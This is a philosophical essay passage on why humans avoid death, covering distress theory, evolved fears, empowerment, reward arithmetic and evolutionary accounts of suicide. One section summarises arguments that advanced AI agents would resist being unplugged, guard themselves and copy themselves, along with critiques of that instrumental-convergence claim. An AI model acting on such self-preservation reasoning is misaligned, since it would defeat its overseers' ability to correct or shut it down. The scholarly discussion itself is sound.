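A creature that wants only to be rid of pain has no reason to care whether it treats the injury or just dulls the pain. *Pain as Reasons*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that pain can motivate. Body-directed behaviour, such as tending a wound, prevents or repairs damage. Pain-directed behaviour, such as taking a painkiller or asking for an epidural, aims only to relieve the pain. If people avoid dangers merely because dangers hurt, they should be willing to relieve the pain and do nothing about the danger whenever that is easier.

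Brand came across this problem while trying to build an artificial pain system. He worked at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, with patients who constantly injured themselves because the disease had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet. With money from the National Institutes of Health, his team and engineers at Louisiana State University designed a glove and a sock with small pressure and temperature sensors. They hoped to keep the useful part of pain without the suffering.

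At first the warning was a sound from a device like a hearing aid, which hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at serious danger. Patients ignored it. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm, decide the glove was giving another false signal and carry on. Blinking lights worked no better. The team reluctantly concluded that the signal had to hurt, and built a coil that delivered a harmless but painful electric shock to the armpit, where leprosy patients usually still have feeling.

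Some of the volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to treat the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule, and resented them. Brand gave up hope when he watched a conscientious volunteer named Charles struggle with a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. Charles put his weight behind the wrench and jerked back as though the coil had shocked him. He then disconnected a wire under his arm, forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. The project took five years and cost more than a million dollars before Brand abandoned it.

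In *The Agony of Reason*, the philosophers Fulkerson and Cohen conclude from this case and later research on substitute alarms that people who can't feel pain tend to ignore warnings until the warnings cause real suffering. The suffering then motivates them to shut off the alarm instead of avoiding the harm.

The first half of this lesson supports the distress theory. The patients knew their hands were in danger and had seen what such injuries had done to others, yet this knowledge had little effect on how they worked. If an abstract wish to keep one's body intact were a strong motive, a loud buzzer should have been enough to change their behavior. The support is limited, though, because the sensors broke down and gave false alarms, so the patients had good reasons to distrust them. The patients were also risking their fingers, not their lives, and someone who ignores a warning about the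 first might still act to protect the second.

The second half is less secure, since Charles is the only patient Brand and Yancey describe disconnecting the shock. He also reconnected the wire once the bolt had moved, which complicates the story, because someone who wanted only to avoid shocks would have left it loose or taken off the glove. Perhaps he wanted to please his doctor. He may also have wanted to protect his hand, though less than he wanted to finish the repair.

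People with normal sensation also use drugs to suppress pain. Brand and Yancey describe Bob Gross, a professional basketball player whose team doctor injected a strong painkiller into his badly injured ankle before a game. Gross felt nothing when a bone in the ankle broke with a snap, and he ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed. The injury ended his career early. Some of Brand's arthritis patients took such large doses of steroids for their pain that their bones lost calcium. When one bedridden woman finally got up, the bones in her feet crumbled.

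A distress theorist can accept all these cases. They show what people do when they can stop pain without removing its cause, which was rarely possible for most of human history. An ancestor with a thorn in her foot had to take it out or keep hurting. When the only way to stop pain is to remove its cause, a creature that cares only about pain will still usually protect its body.

Another advantage of natural pain as a safeguard is that it keeps motivating you after you have decided to endure it. Fulkerson and Cohen illustrate this with an imaginary vaccine that requires the patient to keep still for two minutes with a needle in a vein, or the nurse has to start again. Even if you have weighed the pain against the protection and decided to go through with it, you have to fight the urge to move for the whole two minutes. By contrast, if you decide to go to the beach when you ought to be writing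 a paper, your reasons for writing mostly stop influencing what you do. A desire for a long life might also stop influencing you once you had decided to act against it. Natural selection may therefore have favored pain as a safeguard, particularly in creatures that reason badly about risk.

The argument from missing switches has a limit, because death would also stop the pain. A separate and harder problem is whether a creature that wanted only to end its distress would have any reason to avoid a painless death.

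### Avoiding death to escape the dread of it

In the version of the theory described so far, people avoid death because dying and the things that cause it usually hurt. In another version, the thought of death is itself unpleasant, and people avoid death to escape anxiety. A man who finds a lump in his neck might lie awake worrying, then feel enormous relief when a doctor tells him it is harmless. If Mowrer was right, the relief rewards the visit, and the man will go sooner next time.

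Anxiety about death requires a concept of death, so it can't be what keeps an infant or a mouse alive. Pain and any inborn fears must do that. The anxiety version is more plausible for the calm, considered choices adults make when nothing hurts. If people avoid death because they expect it to be painful, convincing them that it would be painless should remove much of their reluctance to die, apart from any habit left over from earlier learning. If they are instead escaping dread, that assurance will reduce their reluctance only as far as it makes the thought of death less upsetting.

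Dread can be useful because it comes before the danger. Freud distinguished apprehension, a state of expecting danger and preparing for it, from fright, the state of someone who meets danger unprepared. He thought surprise was the main cause of the lasting breakdowns he called traumatic neuroses, and that apprehension protected against them.

But dread is easier to turn off than pain. The man with the lump could calm himself by having a drink, changing the subject or deciding not to see a doctor who might give him bad news. Epicurus's argument that death cannot harm us is also meant to remove the fear, and it does nothing about the lump. If relief from dread were the man's only reason for seeing a doctor, he would have no reason to go once the argument had worked, at least until the lump began to hurt.

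Freud himself doubted that people always avoid distress. Survivors of railway accidents and of the First World War kept dreaming about the disaster and woke in terror, which he found hard to reconcile with the idea that the mind avoids unpleasantness. He also watched an eighteen-month-old boy, who was closely attached to his mother, act out her departures by repeatedly throwing his toys out of sight. Freud wondered whether the boy was mastering the experience or taking revenge for it, and admitted that a single case could not settle the matter. Nobody chooses a nightmare, so the dreams are weak evidence about what people want. But they do suggest that people don't always shut out thoughts that distress them.

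The stranger who offers a painless death is a problem for the anxiety version in particular. Refusing would end the woman's upset, but so would accepting, because he has promised to erase the conversation from her memory. If she wanted only to stop feeling anxious, she would have no reason to prefer either answer. A distress theorist has to say that her brain has attached a negative value to death itself, so that she avoids death as well as thoughts of it.

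In that case, something must have made her dread death. Lucretius, the Roman poet who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse, thought people fail to imagine their own absence. They picture themselves standing beside their own corpse and grieving, as though someone would be left to suffer the loss. Freud attributed the dread to abandonment, and a learning theorist would attribute it to years of experience with pain, funerals and frightened parents. Each of these would let a distress theorist explain the dread without assuming a prior wish to survive, but she may also dread death simply because she wants to live.

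## Two other explanations: separate fears of dangers, and everything else people want

A person could keep out of danger all her life because she has separate inborn fears of particular dangers, or because death would stop her from doing other things she wants to do. In either case, she need not want survival for its own sake or be trying to escape distress.

The separate-fears view is close to the distress theory, since fear is unpleasant. If a person backs away from a cliff because she wants to stop feeling afraid, she is escaping distress, and evolution has only shaped what distresses her. The two views differ if the fear makes her step back directly, as a reflex would, or if she didn't need a painful fall to acquire it.

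### Fears fitted to old dangers

The urge to breathe is a good example of the specific responses that Kirkpatrick and Navarrete had in mind. When you hold your breath, the desperate feeling comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in your blood, not from the shortage of oxygen that would kill you. The two usually happen together, but at high altitude a pilot can run dangerously short of oxygen without carbon dioxide building up, and so without feeling breathless. Air forces therefore train pilots to recognise other symptoms. The urge to breathe is a response to a sign that reliably accompanied suffocation in the past, and it doesn't occur when that sign is missing.

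The best-known experiment involves heights. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed infants on a board across the middle of a large sheet of glass. A patterned cloth lay just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other, creating an apparent drop. The infants' mothers called to them from each side in turn. Of 36 infants aged six to fourteen months, 27 left the board. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled over the apparent drop. Chicks less than a day old also kept to the shallow side.

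The chicks are good evidence for an inborn response, because they had hardly had time to learn one. The infants are weaker evidence, because they had to be old enough to crawl, which gave them months to learn about edges.

Joseph Campos and colleagues tested younger infants in 1970 by lowering them onto each side of the glass. The infants' hearts slowed over the deep side, which usually indicates interest, whereas fear tends to speed the heart up. The infants could apparently see a difference between the two sides but weren't frightened by it.

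Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph (2013) removed the glass and let infants approach a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Twelve-month-olds who had been crawling for some time were good at judging which drops they could manage. Infants of the same age who had just started walking repeatedly stepped off drops that were far too high. A general fear of heights should have stopped both groups. Adolph, Kretch and Vanessa LoBue concluded in 2014 that infants usually avoid a drop because they have learned what their bodies can do, not because they are afraid of it, and that they have to learn this again when they begin to walk.

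These experiments undermine the claim that humans are born afraid of heights, but they don't rule out a fear that develops later, as sexual desire does. Richie Poulton and colleagues (1998), who followed a group of New Zealanders from childhood, found that those who had injured themselves in a fall between the ages of five and nine were *less* likely to fear heights at eighteen. This counts against the idea that people learn the fear from painful falls. Bold children may climb more trees and so fall more often, but if so, something other than falling made the other children cautious.

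Experiments on the fear of snakes show more clearly what evolution might have supplied. Rhesus monkeys born in the wild are terrified of snakes, while monkeys raised in laboratories generally aren't. Susan Mineka and colleagues showed in 1984 that young laboratory monkeys who watched their wild-reared parents react to a snake quickly became afraid too, and most were still afraid three months later. Michael Cook and Mineka then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything this way. They edited video recordings so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys who watched the snake version came to fear snakes, but those who watched the flower version did not come to fear flowers. In another experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

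Cook and Mineka also tested whether flowers are simply harder for monkeys to notice or remember. Monkeys learned to use pictures of flowers as a signal for food about as easily as pictures of snakes, so the difference was specific to fear.

In the learning formula from the previous section, this amounts to a different learning rate for each cue. Suppose the sight of a terrified companion has a value of −10. If the learning rate is 0.5 for snakes and 0.02 for flowers, one episode lowers a snake's value from 0 to −5 but a flower's only to −0.2. Evolution could have set those rates without building in an inborn fear of snakes, let alone an aim of staying alive. This is a compromise between the separate-fears view and the distress theory, because the monkey still learns from something unpleasant but learns to fear some things far more easily than others.

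Disgust may develop in a similar way. Adults recoil from things that could infect them, but when Paul Rozin and colleagues offered toddlers realistic imitation dog faeces made from peanut butter and strong cheese, most of the youngest ate it.

### The man with high cholesterol

Modern people also avoid dangers that no ancestor could have noticed. A man who feels well learns from a blood test that his cholesterol is high. He gives up butter and takes a tablet every evening for twenty years. He can't see, smell or feel high cholesterol, so evolution cannot have given him a fear of it, and the obvious explanation for what he does is that he doesn't want to die.

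A defender of separate fears would reply that reasoning can connect a new danger to an old fear. The doctor tells the man that cholesterol can cause a heart attack. He imagines crushing chest pain and being unable to breathe, which humans have always feared. On this view, he needs to understand cause and effect, but he doesn't need a separate goal of avoiding death.

The reply gains some support from how badly people's fears match the risks. In the United States, snakes kill about five people a year and road crashes kill about forty thousand, yet phobias of snakes are much more common than phobias of cars. Many patients also stop taking their cholesterol tablets within a year or two. People with a strong general aim of avoiding death might be expected to do better. But people commonly neglect distant dangers of all kinds. Many fail to save for retirement, for example, and this doesn't show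 that they don't mind being poor when they are old.

The reply has the same problem as the father's truthful warning about carbon monoxide. If the doctor told the man that without the tablets he would probably die painlessly in his sleep at sixty-five, the warning would trigger none of the old fears, and he would need some other motive to keep taking the tablets. The separate-fears view therefore works best for flinches and sudden alarms. It can show that much of what looks like a survival instinct is not one, which was the critics' point in the dispute over terror management theory, but it does little to explain calm decisions about the distant future.

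### Desires that need a future

The man might say that he takes his tablets because he wants to see his granddaughter grow up. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made such wishes central to his 1973 account of death. He distinguished conditional desires, which you have on the assumption that you will be alive, from categorical desires, which give you something to be alive for. A summary from Pomona College lists breathing, a good night's sleep and not being in pain as conditional desires. If you are going to be alive tomorrow, you would like to have slept well, but you don't stay alive in order to sleep well. Wanting to finish a book or see your children grow up is a categorical desire, because it makes you want the years it will take.

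It is a bad sign for the distress theory that freedom from pain is on the conditional list.

Williams illustrated his view with Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. At 42 she is given an elixir that keeps her at that age, and three hundred years later she is so bored that she no longer wants it. Williams thought this would eventually happen to anyone, since a person of settled character would run out of categorical desires. Critics have answered that her boredom comes as much from her character as from the length of her life. Someone who enjoys music, gossip and dinner might look forward to them indefinitely. Either way, on Williams's account, a person's wish to live depends on her other desires and should fade when they do.

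On his view, the value of survival depends on what a person wants. Suppose the woman who refused the stranger's painless death gives a utility of 100 to her children's doing well, and the probability that they will do well is 0.9 if she lives and 0.7 if she dies. Her survival is then worth 90 − 70 = 20 to her on their account. If the stranger could guarantee that someone else would raise them just as successfully, her survival would be worth nothing on their account, because she could get what she wanted without being there. But if she wants to *watch* them grow up, nobody else can do that for her. So this explanation predicts that people will be more willing to die when others can carry on their work, unless they want to carry it on themselves.

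### Survival as a means to almost anything

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the idea to any sufficiently capable agent. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good opponents. Like the AI that manages a calendar, it would resist being unplugged because it could not pursue its goal once unplugged. For the same reason, it would guard against damage and make copies of itself.

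In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. Bostrom is uncomfortable with Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge that people feel and may struggle to resist. People wouldn't normally say that humans have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves most people's goals by keeping them out of trouble.

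This comparison raises a problem for anyone who applies the argument to people. Many people dread death, but if survival were only a useful means, we might expect them to take precautions dutifully and without dread. A defender can answer that people also become emotional about money, which is useful only for what it buys, because they learn to value it directly. Bostrom himself notes that humans tend to pursue survival as a final goal rather than merely as a means, according to an article from IEET, a think tank concerned with technology and ethics.

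The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions whether survival is a means to almost any goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents them by giving every way the world could turn out a random number for how much she wants it. Each number is drawn independently, and no outcome is likelier than another to get a high one. Suppose Sia can either stay switched on or let someone switch her off. The value of each option to her is a weighted average of these numbers, which all have the same expected size. She is therefore as likely to prefer one option as the other, however intelligent she is.

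He does find a tendency to keep options open. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and can take the day's prize or wait. Taking one ends the game, and she must take the fifth if she gets that far. The first prize has a 20 percent chance of being the one she likes best, so there is an 80 percent chance that she will wait on the first day.

But keeping options open can mean risking death. In another of his examples, Sia can accept a safe offer that ends the game, or take a gamble with a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives the gamble, she gets the same choice again. With a limit of three rounds, she has four possible plans: take the safe offer in the first, second or third round, or never. Three of the four begin with the gamble, because only the gamble can lead to further choices. If she is equally likely to adopt each of the four plans, there is a 75 percent chance that she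 will risk her life in the first round.

Gallow also argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars helpful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a man may agree that extra years would help him with everything he wants to do, and still decide that they aren't worth giving up butter.

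This weakens the explanation of *human* behaviour less than it weakens predictions about an unknown AI. An agent with random desires is as likely to want a particular pebble to be two inches further left after the agent's death as to want anything it would have to live for. But we already know roughly what people want, and most human projects are like the goal of Omohundro's chess robot, which takes many moves to achieve and which only the robot is working on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about the claim that power is a means to most ends. It finds at least some truth in the claim but argues that it may predict little, since we cannot always say which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants.

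### Empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, was the participant in the online discussion who argued that avoiding death is a learned goal. He thinks evolution gave the brain an innate drive for empowerment, so people don't have to work out for themselves that options are useful. Researchers on artificial agents define empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about the later state of the world. In his view, children learn the concept of death from the people around them, and it terrifies them as soon as they grasp it because the dead can't affect anything.

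The measure is easier to follow with numbers. Write A for the action and S for the state that follows. The information that one carries about the other is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that the agent could achieve by varying how often it takes each action.

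Imagine a woman in a hall with four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different town. If she is equally likely to pick any door, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out where she will end up, so H(S) is 2 bits. Once you know which door she picked, no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. With eight doors, it would be 3 bits. If a machine instead sends her to one of the four towns at random, whichever door she opens, H(S) is still 2 bits. But knowing the door no longer tells you where she will end up, so her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0. If she is dead, the outcome is the same whatever she might have done, so H(S) and her empowerment are both 0.

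Nothing is therefore worse than death on this scale. Genes don't have to specify a fear of death, which would require them to pick out a concept the child has not yet learned. Cannell also thinks the drive would explain why children play and why people so quickly see that money is useful. He argues that some such drive is necessary because learners in the real world, unlike those in a video game, rarely receive a score.

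One difficulty is that the effect of a drive for empowerment depends on how far ahead the brain looks. A patient under general anaesthetic for three hours can do nothing, so her empowerment over that time is as low as if she were dead. People accept anaesthetics because they expect to wake up. The drive would have to take account of the years ahead, and it is not obvious how an innate signal could do that before a child has learned to plan.

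Another is that complete helplessness ought to be as bad as death. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and usually communicate by moving their eyes. Most of those who answered described themselves as happy, and few wanted to die. They still had some empowerment, since someone who can spell out words with her eyes can influence a great deal, and unhappy patients may have been less likely to answer. Even so, a person who wanted above all to control what happens would surely be miserable in that condition.

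Cannell's opponent questioned whether the brain needs a drive for empowerment at all. A curious person can work out that having options will let her discover more, and someone who wants status can work out that power will help him get it. Both would value empowerment as a means, and both would be dismayed to learn about death. Cannell replied that empowerment explains the desire for status, not the other way round, though he said he was unsure whether a drive for information fits human learning better.

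The rival drives should have different effects in some cases. A soldier can win lasting glory by dying, so a drive for status should sometimes lead people to accept death, whereas a drive for empowerment should not. A bedridden scholar with a good library has little control over the world but can still learn a lot. If curiosity is her main motive, she should value her life almost as much as she did when she could walk.

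### Fearing death and loving life

People may have more than one main reason for avoiding death, although the arguments so far tend to assume only one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distinguishes fearing death from loving life, and reports that he does both. At primary school he was very afraid of death, and the fear had little to do with missing any particular part of life. Later, when he thought about death more intellectually, arguments about the good things a longer life would contain began to move him. He still thinks fear accounts for most of his wish to avoid death in the distant future. Many of his goals don't extend that far, since he finds it hard to imagine what career success would mean over thousands of years.

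One man's introspection can't establish where his motives came from, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory that allows only one motive. The fear he remembers from childhood doesn't seem to be something he inferred from his plans, because he had it before he had many. Nor does his enthusiasm for the future seem to be relief from a fear, and he hopes it will keep him careful even if the fear goes away. A person can lose one of these motives and keep the other, so if someone stops fearing death and still wants to live, the reason may simply be that she loves her life.

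### What each explanation predicts

Two unusual situations help distinguish the explanations. In one, a healthy and contented widow has no projects or attachments and does not expect to acquire any. In the other, a person learns about a danger that none of her ancestors faced, such as high cholesterol.

| Explanation | The widow with no projects | A danger with no ancestral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
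| Survival is an installed goal | She still wants to live. | People avoid it once they understand that it kills. |
| People avoid death to escape distress | She avoids a painful death, and minds a painless one only if she has learned to dread it. | People avoid it if they expect it to hurt or have learned to dread it. |
| Evolution installed separate fears | She backs away from a cliff like anyone else, but would have no reason to choose a life-saving operation. | People ignore it unless it resembles an old danger or they can connect it to one. |
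| People want to live for the sake of other things | She has no reason to go on living. | People avoid it if it threatens something they still want to do. |
| People have a drive for empowerment | She still wants to live, because she could still do many things. | People avoid it once they see that it would end their power to act. |

It matters that the widow is contented, because in real life people who lose interest in everything are often severely depressed, and depression also causes suffering. If such a person no longer wants to live, the reason might be the loss of her projects or the suffering. The best evidence would come from people who are calm and comfortable and have nothing they want to do, but they are hard to find, since even people who say they have no plans may be looking forward to something as small as lunch.

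New dangers are easier to study, because some resemble old ones and others don't. Nuclear waste and pesticide residues are invisible substances that get into food and water, much as infection does. A fast car on an empty road resembles nothing that used to kill people. If separate fears guide behaviour, people should worry much more about residues than the number of deaths justifies, and much less about driving fast. People do seem to worry in roughly this way, at least until they see the figures.

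## Whether avoiding distress could by itself make an agent avoid death

An agent that wanted only to suffer as little as possible would prefer a painless death to staying alive, if it understood that the dead feel nothing and expected, as everyone does, at least some pain or worry in the years ahead. Most people do not prefer this, so they must want something besides relief from distress.

The argument has four premises: death ends distress, the agent knows this, it expects more distress if it lives than if it dies, and it cares only about avoiding distress. These imply that the agent prefers a painless death. So at least one premise is false of anyone who would refuse such a death, like the woman who turns down the stranger's offer.

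An agent that sought only to minimize its future distress could prefer a painless death without being miserable. Such a death would reduce its future distress to zero, and living could at best match that. Even a contented person with a single headache ahead of her would face slightly less distress if she died painlessly now.

Most people would plausibly refuse the stranger's offer, but the fact that few people die by suicide is weak evidence for this. Real deaths are frightening and often painful, and they devastate families, so the pain and fear might deter even someone who cared only about distress. The stranger's offer is a better test, though people can be wrong about what they would do. Even so, it is hard to believe that many contented people would accept.

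### The arithmetic of living on

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward and punishment, offers a way to put numbers on this. At each step of its life the agent receives a reward, which can be negative, and it tries to make the total as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its face value, a reward two steps away for 81 percent, and so on. An endless life with the same reward r at every step is then worth

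r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r.

Suppose each step brings one unit of distress, so that r is −1 and living on is worth −10. The agent can also end its life, which brings 4 units of distress once and leads to a terminal state with no further reward. Dying is then worth −4, which is better than −10. If dying brings 12 units of distress instead, the agent stays alive, but only because dying is so distressing. If dying again brings 4 units, but every step of life also includes something enjoyable worth 2, each step is worth +1 and living on is worth +10.

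| Reward at each step of life | Value of living on | Value of dying now | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −4 | Dying |
| −1 | −10 | −12 | Living |
| +1 | +10 | −4 | Living |

The agent in the last row avoids death firmly, although nobody gave it a goal of staying alive.

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what an immortal agent does. Suppose the agent must choose between living in a town, where the reward is −1 per step, and a village, where it is −3. The town is worth −10 and the village −30. If we add 2 to every reward, the town is worth +10 and the village −10. The town is better by 20 in both cases, because the agent collects the extra 2 at every step wherever it lives.

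A dead agent doesn't receive the extra 2. In the first row of the table, dying is worth 6 more than living. Adding 2 to every step of life makes living worth 14 more than dying. The choice would stay the same only if the agent kept receiving the extra 2 at every step after its death. Dying would then be worth −4 + 20 = 16 and living 10, which is again a difference of 6.

Watching what people choose, even for years, may not show whether they are avoiding discomfort or seeking comfort. Suppose one woman scores a comfortable hour at 0 and a painful hour at −2, while another scores the same hours at 2 and 0. Both will choose the same chairs, shoes and painkillers. But if being dead scores 0, only the second woman has a reason to refuse a painless death, because she would lose the comfortable hours she values.

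### An agent for which death counts as zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a more general version of this result. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself. They defined death as the point after which an agent no longer perceives or does anything.

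The probabilities AIXI gives to what it will see next can add up to less than 1, unlike ordinary probabilities. Suppose that, after a certain action, it gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing a green light and 0.3 to seeing a red one, and these are the only two things it could see. Martin and his two co-authors interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent will see nothing because it is dead.

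They show that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, where every reward was 0. No programmer has to choose that 0, because a dead agent adds nothing to the total. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for the agent when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. If all its rewards are zero or above, and at least one of its options has a value above zero, the agent will avoid any action that is certain to kill it. If all its rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Both proofs assume that the agent already knows its environment, so its choice is not a mistake.

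Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people actually build may behave differently, and nobody has shown that a human brain adds up rewards over a lifetime. Their result is still useful here, because a person who cared only about avoiding distress would value every experience at zero or below. She would avoid a painless death only if she valued death below zero, and the wish to avoid distress gives her no reason to do that.

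With positive rewards, the agent acts as though it has a powerful survival instinct even though it has none, so behavior that avoids death is not enough to show that avoiding death is a basic goal.

### Denying a premise

An infant or a mouse does not know that death ends distress, so pain can keep it away from danger without making it want death as a relief. It could never learn this from its own experience, and neither could AIXI. Suppose AIXI thinks a river crossing is equally likely to be safe or to kill half of those who try it. After surviving five crossings, it will be 97 percent sure that the river is safe, because it can only observe crossings it survives. As Martin and colleagues point out, AIXI can still believe that a cliff it has never jumped from would be fatal.

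Adults learn about death from other people, and many are taught that it isn't the end. An agent that expects punishment after death has a good reason to stay alive, and one that only thinks punishment possible may have one too. If it sees a one-in-four chance of an afterlife worth −50 and otherwise expects nothing, a painless death is worth −12.5, which is worse than −10. But many people are sure that death is the end and still want to live, and people who confidently expect heaven mostly want to go on living too.

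The second row of the table illustrates another reply, that dying is painful. This reply is weaker than it looks, because everyone dies eventually and the agent can only postpone the pain. If it cares about future pain as much as present pain, it gains nothing by waiting, since dying adds 12 to its total distress whenever it happens and each extra step of life adds 1. The agent has a reason to wait only if a later death would be gentler or if distant pain counts for less. With the discount of 0.9, waiting one step brings the total to 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 instead of 12, so the agent postpones death at every step. People put off the dentist in this way, but a thirty-year-old woman who hopes for fifty more years seems to want the years themselves, not just a delay in the pain of dying.

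A distress theorist can also appeal to dread of death, but dread will keep the agent alive only if it is far worse when the agent considers choosing death than at other times, so that it acts as a large penalty for dying. An agent that stays alive still knows that it will die, and if that knowledge adds half a unit of distress to every step, the value of living on falls from −10 to −15.

That kind of dread needs its own explanation, since an agent that cares only about distress loses nothing by dying painlessly. If a woman learned her dread through years of pain and funerals, it is a value that no longer serves its original purpose. If natural selection made the idea of her own death distressing because people who felt this way survived, it gave her a goal of not dying, and distress motivates her to pursue it.

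The most natural reply is that pleasures count as well, which gives up the claim that people care only about distress. Epicurus might avoid this concession, since he counted a body without pain and an untroubled mind as pleasure. But if a peaceful hour is a positive good, worth 2 and not 0, a sensible person has a reason to want more such hours. Death then takes something good away from her, which makes his claim that death is nothing to us harder to maintain.

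Counting pleasures also creates a problem. It implies that anyone who expects more bad than good will prefer a painless death, yet many people in terrible circumstances want to live. Hope may explain some of this, and so may how far ahead they look. A life of ten steps worth −5 each, followed by an endless run of steps worth +1, is worth about −29 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about +43 with a factor of 0.99. An agent that gives too little weight to the future may therefore fail to see that its life is worth continuing.

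The distress theorist's best reply is that people act on learned values, which can include an aversion to death itself, rather than comparing whole futures as the argument assumes. This reply works, but it changes the theory, because someone with that aversion no longer avoids death *in order to* avoid distress, and the two aims can now conflict.

The argument therefore refutes the view that adults who understand death, and expect it to be painless and final, reject it because they calculate that doing so will reduce their distress. It doesn't refute the claim that their aversion began with pain. It is also compatible with an installed goal of survival, with a drive for empowerment, and with the view that people want to live for the sake of pleasures and projects. Separate inborn fears could still keep people away from cliffs, but they wouldn't explain why someone would calmly refuse the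 stranger's offer.

### Humphrey on the discovery of death

The same problem may have arisen in human evolution. Pain is a fairly reliable safeguard for an animal that doesn't understand death. Humphrey (2018) argues in *The lure of death* that humans, unlike any other animal, came to understand that death ends a person's mental as well as bodily presence. People in physical or mental pain could then see death as a way to end it.

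The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey sets out the idea more fully in *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?*, an essay for general readers in Sapiens. He thinks people had to deduce that death is oblivion because nobody could observe it, and he supposes they did so about 100,000 years ago, when language and symbols appeared. Some would then have dreaded oblivion and gained a new reason to live. He quotes the novelist Philip Roth, who said he was afraid of not being alive and not feeling life. Others, in despair, might have welcomed oblivion.

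Humphrey separates suicides intended to benefit relatives or a group, which could conceivably help a person's genes to spread, from the far more common kind in which the person wants to stop hurting. He calls the second kind a mistake from a biological point of view, and adds that most of the young people who die this way would probably have recovered and gone on to live successful lives. He also cites a survey of 306 patients in Chinese hospitals who had survived a suicide attempt. Of these, 54 percent had thought about it for less than two hours, which seems too short for a considered judgement about the rest of their lives.

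Humphrey argues that early humans would have had no inborn or cultural protection against this danger, since they had never faced it before. He wonders whether suicide, spreading by imitation, caused some of the population crashes that geneticists have inferred from human DNA. He offers no direct evidence for this and accepts that fossils could not provide any. Geneticists have other explanations for the crashes, such as disease and volcanic winters.

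The more modest part of his argument depends on what our ancestors wanted before they understood death. If they already had a strong goal of staying alive, understanding death would have given them something definite to dread but endangered few of them. It would have endangered many only if pain had been the main thing keeping them alive. Pleasure and attachment would also have protected them.

### Soper's two conditions and two lines of defence

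Millner (2020) treats an innate and ever-present drive for self-preservation as an established fact that suicide seems to contradict. The psychotherapist C. A. Soper denies that humans have a general survival instinct, so he needs another explanation of why most people stay alive. He has built the fullest theory of how natural selection might have dealt with the danger of suicide.

In *Towards solving the evolutionary puzzle of suicide*, Soper (2017) argues that suicide was never useful to anyone's genes but is a by-product of two things that are. Pain makes a creature act to end it, and a mature human brain can understand that death would end it. He calls these "pain" and "brain", and thinks that neither is enough alone. He compares the resulting danger to the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads, another serious harm that comes with human intelligence. Selection has limited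 the harm from difficult births, and he expects it to have limited the danger of suicide too.

Soper's main evidence comes from those who meet only one of the conditions. Young children suffer pain and grief as adults do, but according to Wong (2022), in *Review of The Evolution of Life Worth Living*, Soper's case rests on the absence of credible evidence that children under ten, or animals, kill themselves. Soper and a co-author have argued that the capacity for suicide would not have survived natural selection in animals either, unless they had also evolved defences against it. Wong mentions reports of suicide in children as young as six, but notes that these reports lack scientific documentation.

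Suicide is extremely rare among children that young, which fits the premise that an agent must know what death does before it can want death as a relief. This rarity is less useful for deciding whether people have a survival instinct, because a strong inborn wish to live would also protect children from suicide, and an adult with the same wish might lose it, or find it outweighed, in severe distress. Young children also differ from teenagers in other ways, such as being more closely supervised and less able to carry out a plan.

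Soper divides the defences against suicide into a front line, "fenders", and a last line, "keepers", both terms borrowed from football. Each line includes some defences that act on pain and others that act on the brain's ability to form the idea of suicide or carry it out.

The front line keeps the idea of suicide from becoming attractive in the first place. On the pain side, people's mood tends to return to a level somewhat better than neutral, they enjoy pastimes that have no direct biological use, and they see themselves and the world in a flattering light. Soper puts culture on the brain side. In the chapter *Brain-Type Fenders* of his 2018 book *The Evolution of Suicide*, he describes three successive barriers. A taboo keeps people from thinking of suicide at all. Those who do think of it may doubt that it would end their suffering, and those without this doubt may still be convinced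 that it is wrong.

The last line of defence responds to intense, prolonged pain. It either dulls the pain, so that the person is less driven to escape it, or interferes with their ability to plan and act. Soper thinks people need these defences only from around puberty, when they become capable of organising a suicide. He expects the defences to be drastic and damaging, because the alternative is death.

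### Whether mental disorders are defences

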